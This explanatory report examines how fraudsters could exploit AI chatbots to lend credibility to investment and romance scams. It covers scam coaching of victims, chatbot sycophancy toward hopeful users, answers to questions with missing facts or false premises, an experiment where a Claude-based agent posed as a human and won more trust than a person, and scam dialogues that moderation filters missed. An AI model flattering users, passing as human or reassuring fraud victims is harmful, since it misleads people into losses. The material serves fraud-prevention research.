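# How scammers can use AI chatbots to vouch for a fraud

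## The frauds, and what it means for a chatbot to vouch for one

Investment fraud means taking money for an investment that does not exist or that the seller describes falsely. People who receive such an offer often want a second opinion before they pay. They may ask a bank, a relative or a financial adviser, and many now ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. If the answer sounds favourable, the scheme gains support from a source that has no connection with the fraudster, so fraudsters have a reason to try to influence the answer.

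These chatbots run on large language models, programs that compose text from patterns in a vast body of writing. Their only information about the user's situation is what the user has typed or given them access to. Models also show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or please the user even when that makes the answer less accurate. This comes partly from training, because developers tune models on people's ratings of answers, and people often like to be told they are right. A chatbot connected to search also bases its answers on web pages it retrieves, so its reliability depends on those pages, some of which fraudsters may have written.

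There is good evidence that fraudsters coach victims to mislead their banks, and that fraudulent web pages have misled chatbots. There is no confirmed case of a scam script that told a victim what to ask a chatbot. That tactic is still an inference from what scammers already do with other outsiders, such as banks.

### Romance baiting

Romance baiting is a fraud in which a scammer builds a relationship with the victim over weeks or months, then leads them to a fake investment platform. It is also known as pig butchering, a name some researchers avoid because it dehumanises the victims. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a paper for USENIX Security 2026, gives a detailed account of the business from the inside. Between 2022 and 2025, the team interviewed five victims and 145 insiders of scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Most of the insiders were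 low-level workers, predominantly survivors of trafficking.

Operators first contact people in bulk, through texts that seem meant for someone else or through dating apps and social networks. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) also lists advertisements and investment groups whose members pose as industry insiders. Within the first few conversations, the operator has to find out the target's age, job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then decides whether to continue. It drops people who have little money, rarely answer or keep raising doubts. The others move to an encrypted messaging app, beyond the reach of the first platform's safeguards.

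The operator then spends weeks or months building trust through daily messages, posing as someone attractive and self-made. One survivor of a compound in Myanmar described playing a successful woman in the beauty industry, a trade the scammers chose because most men would not ask about it in detail. The operator brings up money slowly, as advice from a friend who has done well.

Once the victim trusts the persona, the low-level worker hands the conversation to senior staff, who bring the victim onto the investment platform. A trafficking victim told the researchers that a replica trading site, including its source code, cost a little over $200 on a Chinese shopping site. The platform displays invented profits. Early on it often pays out a small withdrawal in real money, and then the scammers press the victim to invest larger sums. According to the FBI, they also offer loans so that victims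 can invest more than they have.

The fraud usually becomes visible when the victim tries to withdraw a large amount. The platform reports a frozen account or a system error, or demands taxes and fees before it will release the money. Victims who pay get another demand. When victims have nothing left, the scammers disappear. Some victims then hear from a supposed recovery service, which is another scam.

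### Affinity fraud

Affinity fraud spreads through trust within a group, such as a church, an ethnic community or a profession. The promoter is usually a member, or pretends to be one, and early investors recruit others in good faith.

Edwin Brant Frost IV, a prominent Georgia Republican who ran First Liberty Building & Loan in the town of Newnan, was sentenced in October 2026 to 15 years in federal prison. According to *First Liberty president charged with multi-million-dollar Ponzi scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Georgia, Frost told investors that their money would fund short-term loans to small businesses, and promised returns of 8 to 18 percent, with interest paid monthly. Instead, he ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money, and spent more than $5 million on himself and on causes he favoured, including over $570,000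 in political contributions. He raised at least $140 million from at least 300 people. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud in May 2026, and prosecutors put the losses at more than $76 million, as The Associated Press reported in *Prominent Georgia Republican gets 15 years in prison after pleading guilty* (2026).

First Liberty attracted investors by appealing to shared identity. It advertised on right-wing media as part of a "patriot economy", WSB-TV reported, and Frost presented it on YouTube as a pro-Christian company that helped small ministries grow. Federal regulators accused it of targeting conservative and faith-based investors, according to *First Liberty founder Brant Frost IV sentenced to 15 years in prison* (Sicurella and Yamanouchi, 2026). Even after Frost pleaded guilty, dozens of supporters filled half the courtroom at his sentencing, which angered an investor who had worked in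 finance, the columnist Torpy (2026) wrote in *Day of reckoning comes for financier who fleeced the flock*.

Smaller schemes work the same way. In Florida, Bonel Pierre pitched a savings club in person at churches, mostly to Haitian Americans, according to the Florida Office of Financial Regulation's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to Prison for Affinity Fraud* (2025). In November 2026 a jury convicted a Texas pastor, Richard Garcia, over a scheme to buy and resell church buildings in which more than 70 victims lost over $6 million. Investors were often told to label their transfers as donations to a church (Once, *Texas pastor's church-flipping pitch ends in federal conviction*, 2026), so a bank employee who looked at one would have seen a gift.

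### When victims look for a second opinion

A victim of a romance-baiting fraud has reason to consult someone outside it at several points. When the platform's name first comes up, the victim would naturally ask whether the company is real. Before making a large deposit, or taking out a loan to fund one, the victim might ask whether the risk is sensible, and a bank or a spouse may raise that question without being asked. When a withdrawal is blocked, the victim might ask whether investors normally pay tax before they can take out their own money. After the loss, the victim may want to know if a recovery service is honest. These points are inferred from the structure of the fraud and are not based on a survey of victims.

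Two features of the fraud make the timing worse for the victim. Operators drop persistent doubters early, so the people who reach the investment stage are those who did not press their doubts. Operators also let victims make a small early withdrawal. A cautious person would test an unknown platform this way, so the successful withdrawal serves as a kind of second opinion. By the time such a victim asks anyone else, they are likely to ask about a detail of the scheme and assume that the scheme itself is honest.

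In affinity fraud, investors tend to ask another member of the group whether the investment is sound. At First Liberty, an investor who asked a friend at church might have heard, truthfully, that the interest arrived every month. A chatbot, by contrast, is attractive because it has no ties to the congregation or anyone else involved.

There is better evidence on where people turn for money advice in general. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports a Gallup survey of adults in both countries. Of the Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year, 73 percent did their own research on the internet, 35 percent asked family, 32 percent asked a professional adviser and 23 percent asked friends. Fraudsters prepare victims for some of these conversations through scam coaching, which means telling them what to say, hide or check when they deal with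 an outsider.

### Losses, and how many people ask chatbots

Americans reported losing $8.65 billion to investment fraud in 2025, more than to any other type of crime in complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The bureau puts cryptocurrency investment fraud alone at $7.2 billion, and its description of that fraud closely matches romance baiting. It lists another $929 million under confidence and romance fraud. The 72,984 complaints of investment fraud averaged about $118,500 each, compared with $20,699 for all complaints. The FBI's figures have no separate category for affinity fraud, and victims of a scheme that spreads by word of mouth in a church may never report it to a centre for internet crime.

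In a June 2026 YouGov survey of American adults, 14 percent of investors without a current financial adviser said they used AI tools to learn about investment products or strategies. Among Generation Z, the share was 25 percent. Gallup asked about financial guidance of every kind and found a similar level of use. About three quarters of American adults had sought some guidance, and 18 percent of those had used AI tools, which is roughly one adult in seven.

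Numbers from Britain are much higher. *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a July 2026 survey by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator. Four in five less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing. The sample explains much of the gap, since all 666 respondents were aged 18 to 40 and already held investments or were considering them. None of these surveys counts people who asked a chatbot about a fraudulent offer.

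Age also limits what one can conclude, because the people who lose the most money to internet crime are, for now, the least likely to ask chatbots about money. People over 60 reported $7.7 billion of the $20.9 billion in losses that the FBI counted across all internet crime, the most of any age group. In the Gallup survey, 7 percent of baby boomers, who make up most of that group, consulted AI about money, the lowest share of any generation. About a quarter of Generation Z and millennials did.

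### The unwitting validator

An unwitting validator is a genuine third party whose answer makes a fraud look sound. Lawyers and auditors have played the part for a long time. Here the third party is a chatbot that the fraudster does not control, and to say that it vouches for a scheme is shorthand for the effect of its answer on the victim. Four conditions define the role:

1. The assistant is genuine. It is the product that the victim believes it to be.
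2. The fraudster influences the question, the sources that the chatbot reads, or the use that someone makes of the answer.
3. The victim takes the answer as independent of the fraudster.
4. The answer raises the victim's confidence in the scheme.

Suppose a fake platform demands tax before a withdrawal, and its "customer service" suggests that the victim ask any chatbot whether investors owe tax on cryptocurrency gains. In many countries they do, and a chatbot will say so. The victim reads the answer as confirmation that the demand is legitimate, although no honest platform would collect the tax that way. Such an answer is a false reassurance, meaning that a typical victim would read it as support for the scheme even if each sentence in it is true.

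Whether an answer is falsely reassuring depends on what it says and how people would ordinarily read it, while the fourth condition concerns what happens to a particular victim, so either can hold without the other. A victim may ignore a falsely reassuring answer and walk away, and a careful answer full of warnings may still do harm if the fraudster explains the warnings away or passes on only the favorable parts.

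The third condition looks easy to meet. In the FCA's survey, 44 percent of respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32 percent thought they could get compensation if it went wrong. Some of these people would assume that a chatbot is officially overseen as well as independent.

Evidence on the fourth condition is thinner. Among investors without an adviser, YouGov found that 54 percent of those who used AI for investment information felt very or extremely confident in managing their investments, compared with 35 percent of the whole group. YouGov notes that confident people may simply be more willing to try AI. Gallup found that only 3 percent of Americans had a great deal of confidence in AI as a source of financial guidance. But a victim who already wants to believe may need very little support. In the FCA's younger sample, 38 percent thought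 it was fine to make an investment decision based on AI output alone.

### What falls outside the definition

Most public discussion of AI and fraud is about scammers using AI themselves. In 2025 the FBI recorded 22,364 complaints linked to AI, with losses of $893 million. The bureau is referring to fake profiles, cloned voices and forged identity documents, as KTVU explained in *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*. These figures therefore don't show how often a victim's own chatbot has reassured them.

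From late 2024 on, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders from romance-baiting compounds about AI, and all of them reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Operators use it to polish drafts and translate messages, and they paste in a victim's chat history to get a suggested reply. Some managers had begun to distribute libraries of prompts that worked well, such as an instruction to translate into Spanish in a warm tone, but these were for the operators' own use. In these cases the model is genuine and its output helps the fraud. But the third condition isn't met, because the victim believes the words come from a friend or lover and doesn't know that a chatbot was involved.

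The same team ran an experiment to see whether an AI could build the necessary trust on its own. The researchers told volunteers from a university community that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a university staff member with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was a software agent that ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o for summaries and as a backup. The agent split its messages into bursts, made small typing errors, delayed its replies and went offline at night. Both partners followed a week-long agenda based on scam playbooks, but had to keep the relationship platonic.

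On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who completed the study, about ten (46 percent) complied with the AI's request and about four (18 percent) with the human's. Volunteers also gave the AI a higher overall trust score, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.007), and sent it well over half of their messages.

The experiment was small, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The two partners recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, which may account for part of the gap. The human partners lacked a real scammer's months of practice, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger. Still, the experiment showed that an AI from early 2025 could keep a stranger's trust for a week while passing as a person. The researchers also ran three commercial moderation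 filters on 250 synthetic dialogues from the early stages of the fraud. The filters correctly detected none of them, because the friendly conversation contained nothing to flag.

A counterfeit assistant fails the first condition. In February 2026 the security company Malwarebytes found a website selling "Google Coin", a cryptocurrency that does not exist, through a chatbot that used the name and style of Google's Gemini. *Scammers use fake “Gemini” AI chatbot to sell fake “Google Coin”* (Dasic, 2026) describes how the bot responded to the company's analysts. It predicted that $395 of coins would be worth $2,755 once trading began, a sevenfold gain. It would not name a registered entity or a regulator, would not accept that the project could be a scam under any circumstances, and passed harder questions to an unnamed "manager". The scheme relied on people's trust in a well-known assistant,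 but Google's product had no part in it. Changes to the real Gemini's answers would not have stopped this bot, but they could matter a great deal to someone who asked the real Gemini about Google Coin.

A forged screenshot fails the same condition because no chatbot produced the words in it. A cropped screenshot of a real conversation does fall within the definition, because the assistant gave the answer and the fraudster shaped its use by cutting out the warnings.

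Chatbots also make mistakes that no fraudster has arranged. American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice* reports that in a test by the comparison site Psyfi Money, Claude wrongly described the cryptocurrency exchange Binance as registered with the FCA. That error might well have reassured a reader. The case doesn't meet the second condition, because nobody had steered the question or planted a source. It would if a fraudster noticed such an error and sent victims to ask the question that produces it.

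### Two hard cases

A woman who has fallen for a man she knows only from his messages might ask a chatbot about the advantages of his trading platform. She might not mention that she has never met him, because she expects a lecture. Even if he has never mentioned chatbots to her, the answer could mislead her as badly as one he had arranged. Sycophancy increases this risk because it makes the chatbot more likely to answer in the hopeful tone of her question.

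A workable test of whether he influenced the question is who chose its words and decided what to leave out. Everything she believes about the platform came from him, but if that counted as influence, the second condition would exclude nobody, because every deceived person asks on the basis of the deception. If she chose the words and the omissions herself, she has received a false reassurance and the chatbot is not an unwitting validator. If he told her to ask only about fees, or not to mention the relationship, the question has a coached framing, meaning that the fraudster chose its wording or which facts to include.

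Some cases fall between the two. She may write "verification tax" because the platform's messages use that term, although nobody told her to repeat it. Strictly, the wording is the fraudster's, so the case is just inside the definition. The chatbot may receive the same message in all three versions. The definition can settle who is responsible for a misleading question, but a model cannot use it to tell from the text alone which version it has received.

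The other case is a church member who sincerely believes in an investment, asks a chatbot about it, and forwards the reply to the congregation's group chat, where it may persuade others. If the promoter suggested the question or supplied the description used in it, the definition fully applies to the people who read the reply. The promoter's influence still reaches them through the member, whose sincerity makes the reply look more independent than if the promoter had sent it.

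If the member thought of the question alone and shared the answer without being asked, the promoter has influenced nothing, and the chatbot is not yet an unwitting validator. It becomes one when the promoter reposts the answer or reads it out at a meeting, because the promoter is then directing its use. No documented case exists, but the behavior of First Liberty's supporters suggests how such a message might spread in a group that already trusts the promoter. Readers would probably see the answer without the question, so they could not tell what information the chatbot lacked.

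## How scammers coach victims in what to say and what to check

A bank employee who asks about a large payment depends on the customer's answers, much as a chatbot depends on what the user types. The bank can see the account and the payee, but the customer has to explain what the payment is for. In scam coaching, the fraudster supplies that explanation. Most of the evidence for this coaching comes from banks and from victims' descriptions of dealing with them.

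### Scripts and cover stories for the bank

In August 2026 ANZ, one of Australia's largest banks, warned its customers that coaching was on the rise. Its *Would I lie to you?* (2026) describes criminals who build trust over days or weeks, then train victims to get large payments, sometimes their life savings, past the bank and into a fake investment. In cryptocurrency frauds, the scammer may tell victims to assure staff that they have no help from a third party, have done their own research and know what they are doing. A bank would ask about these points to find out whether someone is steering the customer, so coaching can make a victim sound like a careful investor.

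The scammer also gives the victim a reason to lie, such as “the bank doesn’t want you to make money with crypto”, an example from Ben Verhoef, who leads ANZ's work on scams. A victim who believes this can see lying as self-defence. Verhoef said some customers repeat the scammer's lines to get a payment through even after the bank's monitoring system flags it. A branch employee with more than fifteen years at the bank had seen customers walk in wearing headphones, or with a phone in a pocket, while someone told them what to say.

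Regional Australia Bank's *Are you being coached?* calls the same practice a "coached payment scam" and adds that the offender may tell the customer to request a higher internet banking limit. Neither bank gives a number of cases. Banks also have some interest in stressing that customers misled them, since that is relevant to who should bear the loss.

The British consumer group Which? campaigns for banks to reimburse victims, so its interests are opposed to the banks', but its evidence agrees with theirs. For Which?'s *The Psychology of Scams*, the research agency Basis interviewed 20 people in July and August 2022, five victims each of impersonation, investment, purchase and romance scams. All had lost at least £500 by bank transfer. After a first call to build rapport, each person spent about 90 minutes describing how the fraud had unfolded. Which? changed their names.

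Bella, 29, lost £7,750 to a fake investment. The scammers told her not to mention "coin" or "crypto" in the payment reference, because some countries restrict crypto trading. She thought they were making sure she didn't miss the opportunity. Ruth, 54, lost £9,000 to a caller who posed as her bank's fraud department. He described each payment screen, including the fraud warning, before it appeared and told her what to press.

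Aliyah, a 19-year-old student, also believed she was talking to her bank. The caller had her pay in instalments, which kept each payment under the bank's transfer limit, and told her this would stop a hacker from noticing. He said a warning would appear with the first payment and he would remove it for the next. The second payment brought no warning, as usually happens when a customer pays the same person again. It looked to Aliyah as if he controlled her account, so the bank's safeguard helped convince her.

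These interviews are good evidence of how coaching works, but not of how common it is or how often it fails, because everyone in the sample had paid and only five of the 20 had lost money to an investment scam.

A false payment description can also mislead anyone who reviews the transfer later. In *Group Chats as a Gateway to Investment Scams*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tells investors to be wary if they have to say a payment is for something else, such as luxury watches or furniture. The donation labels in Richard Garcia's church-property scheme had a similar effect. The SEC also advises people not to invest with anyone who tells them to lie to their bank about a withdrawal.

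### Answers prepared for other people's doubts

Relatives are harder for a scammer to prepare for, since they may know the victim well and can ask anything. Which?'s *The psychology of scams*, a shorter article on the same research, reports that scammers manipulated victims into dismissing warnings from family and friends as well as from banks. In the individual stories, though, the scammers mostly kept relatives from hearing about the payment in time to object. Remi, who lost £1,500 to an investment scam, heard that the offer was open to only ten people, so he saw no reason to mention it to anyone. Aliyah's caller said the matter was sensitive and asked her to be alone, so she sent her sister out of the room.

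Some victims keep the secret without any coaching. Francesca, 63, hid an online relationship from her family because she expected them to think she was desperate. A relative's warning can also fail for other reasons. AsiaOne's *Elderly man loses $70k to fake 'AI Robot' investment scheme* (2026) describes a 68-year-old man in Singapore who lost money to a fake "AI Robot" product even though his son had told him it was a scam. The case is not evidence that anyone had coached him on how to answer his son. By contrast, the brother of Katie, another person in the Which? research, became suspicious and messaged the supposed boyfriend himself. The man blocked Katie, and she realised that she had lost her £4,000 to a scammer.

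The clearest example of a prepared answer comes from an alleged fraud on companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit in November 2026. "Super intelligence" is the department's term for AI. Police had arrested the three in Spain and the United Kingdom. The United States is seeking their extradition, and no court has tested the allegations.

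Prosecutors allege that the group targeted thousands of companies and stole about $129 million. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) explains that an employee, often in accounting, would receive an email that seemed to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential deal. The fraudsters used AI to imitate the executive's voice and sometimes his face on a phone or video call. They then referred the employee to a supposed lawyer, who was another member of the group. Soall allegedly kept a handwritten script for this part, titled "Lawyer Call".

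Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* quotes the script from the indictment. If the employee asked whether any colleagues had signed the nondisclosure agreement, the lawyer was to reply that the chief executive had expected the question and that the answer was "not yet". Another passage explained that confidentiality mattered more than usual because the company to be acquired was publicly listed, and it brought up insider trading. An employee who accepted this would feel that asking a colleague meant going behind the chief executive's back.

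Aliyah's caller used the same technique when he told her about the warning in advance. If a fraudster has predicted a victim's doubt, the doubt seems to confirm the story when it arises. Scammers could easily adapt this to families. In a hypothetical case, a scammer might tell a victim that her son will call the investment a scam because he doesn't understand crypto. The evidence of rehearsed answers to relatives is much weaker, however, than the evidence of scripts for talking to banks.

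### Genuine checks that prove too little

Fraudsters also invite some checks. Aliyah ignored the first call, and when she answered the second, the caller asked her to confirm that his number was legitimate by looking on the bank's website. She found that it was her local branch's number. But callers can make any number appear on the recipient's phone, which is known as spoofing, so the match didn't show who was calling. She transferred £1,000, believing the account belonged to the police and her money would be safe there.

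The name of a real business can mislead in the same way. Steady Tap's *Someone Online Wants to Help Me Invest in Crypto* recounts a case that Georgia's Attorney General shared in November 2026, in which someone contacted a woman on LinkedIn and sent her a link to a fake version of a real crypto app. If she had looked up the app's name, she could have found accurate information about the real product and taken it as a good sign. The group in the $129 million case allegedly used the names of real lawyers, often from the world's 50 largest firms, so an employee who searched for one would probably have found a real lawyer at a real firm.

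An app-store listing is weak evidence too. Steady Tap sensibly treats a link from a stranger, in place of a download from the phone's own store, as a sign of a scam, but the store's apps aren't necessarily safe. The SEC warns that a well-known store may offer an app even when neither the app nor the trading activity inside it is legitimate. A store may review the software without learning whether the operator buys the assets shown on the screen.

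Registration is a harder case, because looking up a firm in an official register is usually good advice. Sometimes the check works. The SEC alleges in a case against Morocoin and several other platforms that they falsely claimed to have licences from regulators, including the SEC itself. An investor could have exposed such a claim by asking the regulator. But fraudsters can also put false information into official records. The same alert links to a Justice Department announcement about a Hong Kong businessman indicted for his alleged role in filing false investment-adviser forms with the SEC on behalf of sham firms. The firms were part of a "ramp-and-dump" scheme, in which fraudsters drive up a share price and then sell to the people they have persuaded to buy. Anyone who looked up such a firm might have found a genuine government record of a false filing. Ordinary company registration generally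 proves even less, since it shows that a legal entity exists but little about its business.

All of these checks provide information about a name, but a victim also needs to know whether the person on the phone and the account that will receive the money belong to that name. To find out, the victim needs contact details that didn't come from the person making the offer. The SEC recommends looking up the firm with the SEC's search tool and using the phone number or website in the firm's client relationship summary, a standard disclosure document. For companies, Brinsa suggests calling the chief executive on a number the company already has, and having someone who wasn't on the original call confirm the receiving account. These steps work against impostors, but they offer much less protection when the firm itself is a sham, because the scammers answer its phone.

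A scammer does not have to tell victims what to check if he can predict what they will check. Mark, 41, spent months investigating a woman who sold cheap phones and tablets online. He read her reviews, went through the reviewers' profiles and looked up her business address on an online map. Nobody had told him to make these checks, but a careful buyer would make them, and what he found supported her story. He became convinced that the reviewers were real people, paid £550 for an iPad and never received it.

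### What banks do about coached customers

ANZ trains branch staff to spot signs of coaching, such as the headphones and rehearsed story its employee described, and to help customers verify what is happening before the money leaves. The bank also uses an automated system that looks for suspicious transactions, and Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account. Confirmation of Payee probably does little when the scammer has told the customer the account holder's real name and given a reason for it. ANZ's warning includes no figures on how many coached payments these measures stop.

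Banks also warn customers directly. ANZ, for example, tells them to stop all contact with anyone who instructs them on what to say, or not say, to their bank. This is sensible because the customer, unlike the bank, knows about the instruction. But the advice has to reach the customer before the scammer's explanation does, because someone who already believes that the bank wants to keep people out of crypto will have a reason to dismiss it.

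According to Which?, British banks' terms allow them to delay a payment when they reasonably suspect fraud. The warnings seen or heard by the people Which? interviewed did not stop them from paying. Susan, 64, thought a cashier had asked whether the request was genuine, but at the time she was sure it came from her daughter. People who heeded a warning and kept their money would not have qualified for the study, so it doesn't show how often warnings work.

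In the $129 million case, an employee of a New York investment bank authorised a wire to a group seeking about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped it. About a month later, prosecutors say, a Rhode Island bank lost roughly $2.68 million to the same routine. Brinsa points out that the indictment does not explain why the New York back office stepped in. Perhaps the script, written for the employee on the call, did not influence staff who had never spoken to the supposed lawyer. If so, a control that doesn't depend on the deceived person's answers may work better than more questions, but one stopped wire is weak evidence for that.

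### Whether the coaching extends to chatbots

A limited search of English-language news found no confirmed case of a scam script with instructions for victims to ask a chatbot. The tactic may still exist, because the search did not cover victim forums, court files or Chinese-language reporting, where such a script would be more likely to appear.

Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) includes the account that Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old Kenyan, gave Reuters of his four months as a forced labourer in KK Park, a scam compound on the border of Myanmar and Thailand. He said he posed as a wealthy investor to American estate agents, following his bosses' day-by-day script for a week-long fraud. When an agent asked him about crypto or a local housing market, he copied the question into ChatGPT to get a credible reply. Reuters could not verify his whole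 story, but an anti-trafficking group confirmed that he was among several Kenyans freed from the compounds.

Okindo had seen that a chatbot could satisfy a sceptical target, but nothing in his account suggests that he or his bosses told anyone to consult ChatGPT. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes a scam network in Cambodia whose accounts OpenAI banned. The criminals were using the chatbot themselves, and nothing in the article suggests that they told anyone else to consult it.

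In other cases, what the victim asked the AI mattered, but nobody is known to have coached the victim. Cohen (2026) reports in *How AI search aided scam from phony NFL player, fake financial advisor* that an alleged $1.3 million romance fraud gained credibility when AI search results reflected fabricated online identities. InternetUA's Ukrainian-language article *Користувач втратив $2,1 млн після фішингового посилання з відповіді ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a cryptocurrency user said he lost about $2.1 million after he asked ChatGPT where to exchange one token for another and followed a link in the answer. He appears to have thought of the question himself.

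Aliyah's phone call is the best reason to expect scammers to coach victims in what to ask a chatbot. The scammer sent her to a source he didn't control, with a narrow question whose true answer he already knew. A scammer could use the same method with a chatbot instead of the bank's website. A chatbot would also fit the script that ANZ describes, because a customer who has spent an evening asking one about crypto can truthfully say that she has done her own research.

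Scammers also have reasons not to coach victims in using chatbots. They have to get past banks because a bank can block a payment, but a chatbot can't, so a victim who never thinks of asking one is no obstacle. Scammers also can't predict a chatbot's reply as reliably as a phone number on a website, and the reply might include a warning about romance scams. A cautious scammer might prefer to tell victims that chatbots are biased against crypto, just as others tell them that banks are. That would also be scam coaching, although the chatbot would not be vouching for anything, and it is equally undocumented.

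The older evidence contains no examples of scammers coaching victims in what to ask a chatbot, but this is little reason to conclude that they do or don't. Basis finished its interviews for Which? in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's public release, and ANZ was writing about customers' conversations with its own staff. Investigators who look for coached questions should be able to find traces of them, since the scammer's message suggesting a question and the victim's conversation with the chatbot could both be on the same phone.

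## How the wording of a question can draw a false reassurance

A question coached by a scammer could draw a false reassurance from a chatbot without looking suspicious, because honest people ask many of the same things. No known scam script contains such a question, so any examples have to be hypothetical.

### Flattery and missing information

A chatbot can fail a victim through flattery, which is a failure of honesty. It has enough information to see that the scheme looks wrong, but it softens its answer because she clearly hopes to hear that all is well. Even a chatbot that never flatters anyone can mislead her through a failure of information, when it answers truthfully but she has asked the wrong question or left out facts that matter.

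One way to detect flattery is to keep the facts fixed and change only the user's attitude. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, did this with six models, which had to judge personal conflicts, compare pairs of answers and take sides in public debates. The researchers added a remark that favoured one answer, or a matching remark against it, and calculated

S = log₁₀(P₊ / P₋),

where P₊ is how often the model gave that answer after the favourable remark and P₋ is how often it did so after the unfavourable one. A score of 0 means the remark made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model gave the answer ten times as often when the user leaned that way. Scores were mostly positive and tended to rise as the user sounded more certain, although Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned slightly against the user on the debate questions. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier evidence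 that a user's confidence and appeals to authority also affect how readily models give way.

Bhalla and Gligorić removed most of the effect by having the models work out what they would have answered if the user had suggested the opposite. For most models, the score on the debate questions then fell close to zero. When the user sounded certain, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40, roughly a 25-fold difference, to 0.02. But this exercise only helps with flattery. A model that imagines a doubtful user instead of a hopeful one gains no information about who suggested the investment.

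Experiments on fraud also need to distinguish a chatbot's flattery from the effect of withheld facts. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested whether an investor's enthusiasm weakens a chatbot's warnings. The description of each scheme stayed the same, so the test measured only flattery.

### Leaving out decisive facts

Suppose a woman of 58 asks whether it is reasonable to put a tenth of her savings into cryptocurrency. A chatbot might sensibly reply that some people do, provided they can afford to lose the money. She has not mentioned that a man she has never met proposed the investment, that her deposits go to a platform he chose, or that the platform blocked her last withdrawal. The man's proposal would suggest romance baiting, his choice of platform would raise doubts about whether she is buying any cryptocurrency at all, and a blocked withdrawal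 is among the clearest signs of fraud.

The chatbot's advice is decent, but for a different person, one who uses an ordinary exchange and had the idea herself. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes this kind of failure, in which a model may invent key details missing from a question and then answer the completed version. Asking for those details would be better. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models hold back when they can't properly answer. It accepts a request for clarification as a good response to an unclear question and counts a single answer with no disclaimer as a failure.

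Chatbots sometimes ask for missing information. When Which? asked five AI tools how much a person could borrow for a mortgage, all five asked for the user's salary, and three also asked for the deposit. Which? also asked about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions, without naming a country, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity gave information that would not have applied in Britain. The mortgage question has an obvious gap, because nobody can work out the answer without an income, but the insurance question looks complete, as does the woman's question about her savings.

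A model may answer a question even when information is obviously missing. For *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), researchers withheld the second half of a user's final message about a health problem. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a detailed three-month plan for mild postpartum depression without acknowledging that important clinical information might be missing. In another, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote that the question seemed to have been cut off, guessed the rest and answered anyway. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the failure, and they accept that a clinician might approve of Gemini's answer if it came with conditions and safety advice. Missing information does not fully explain Gemini's answer, since the model had detected the gap, and an honest answer has to make clear how much depends on the guess.

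### Asking about a true part of the scheme

A victim could also ask about one genuine part of a scheme, for example whether a trading platform has registered with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The correct answer may be yes. FinCEN (2024) warned that scammers, some of them running romance-baiting schemes, file false information to register as money services businesses, then present the registration as a licence or official approval. Some direct victims to FinCEN's search page.

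FinCEN does not approve or license these businesses when they register. The FBI (2024) still advises people to check the register before using a service that transmits cryptocurrency, but cautions that a listing is not an endorsement. The check is useful mainly for identifying firms that should be registered but aren't.

A chatbot that answered only "yes" would have told the truth, but a useful answer would also address what the victim really wants to know, which is whether her money is safe. For instance, the chatbot could mention that nearly all states require these businesses to hold a state licence, and that the fraudulent firms FinCEN analysed generally had none where they claimed to operate.

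### Building in a false premise

A victim whose withdrawal is stuck might ask a chatbot how long the money usually takes to arrive after she pays the release tax. Her question assumes that the tax is real and that paying it will release the money. If the chatbot replies with typical bank processing times, it accepts both assumptions without stating either.

In September 2025, Which? researchers asked six AI tools how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a British tax-free savings or investment account. The question overstated the allowance, which was £20,000. Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* reports that ChatGPT and Copilot did not notice the error and gave advice that could have led someone to exceed the limit.

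This was one question put to products that have since changed, so it is weak evidence of how often today's chatbots accept a false premise. It does show that the mistake can happen even when the correct figure is public. The question expressed no hope of a particular answer, so a user's eagerness can't explain the mistake. The tools apparently accepted the figure and did the task. A fake release tax is harder to check in that there may be no independent account of the platform's rules, but easier in that official warnings about investment fraud describe this very demand.

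### Demanding a yes or no

Someone might ask a chatbot whether people can make money by trading cryptocurrency, and want only a yes or no. "Yes" is true, but a one-word answer leaves no room to add that most of what matters depends on the platform, or that the question has little to do with whether a particular offer is honest.

A one-word answer also depends on how the user asks. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, from a cat's name to a job offer. Each decision had two reasonable options, and Parikh asked about both, so a model's own preference could not explain the results. Nearly every model agreed more often when the user had already stated a preference. In most model families, newer models resisted some leading questions more than older ones did. But the models that resisted still tended to agree when the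 user expressed the same preference differently, so Parikh does not interpret the resistance as a general wariness of users who want approval.

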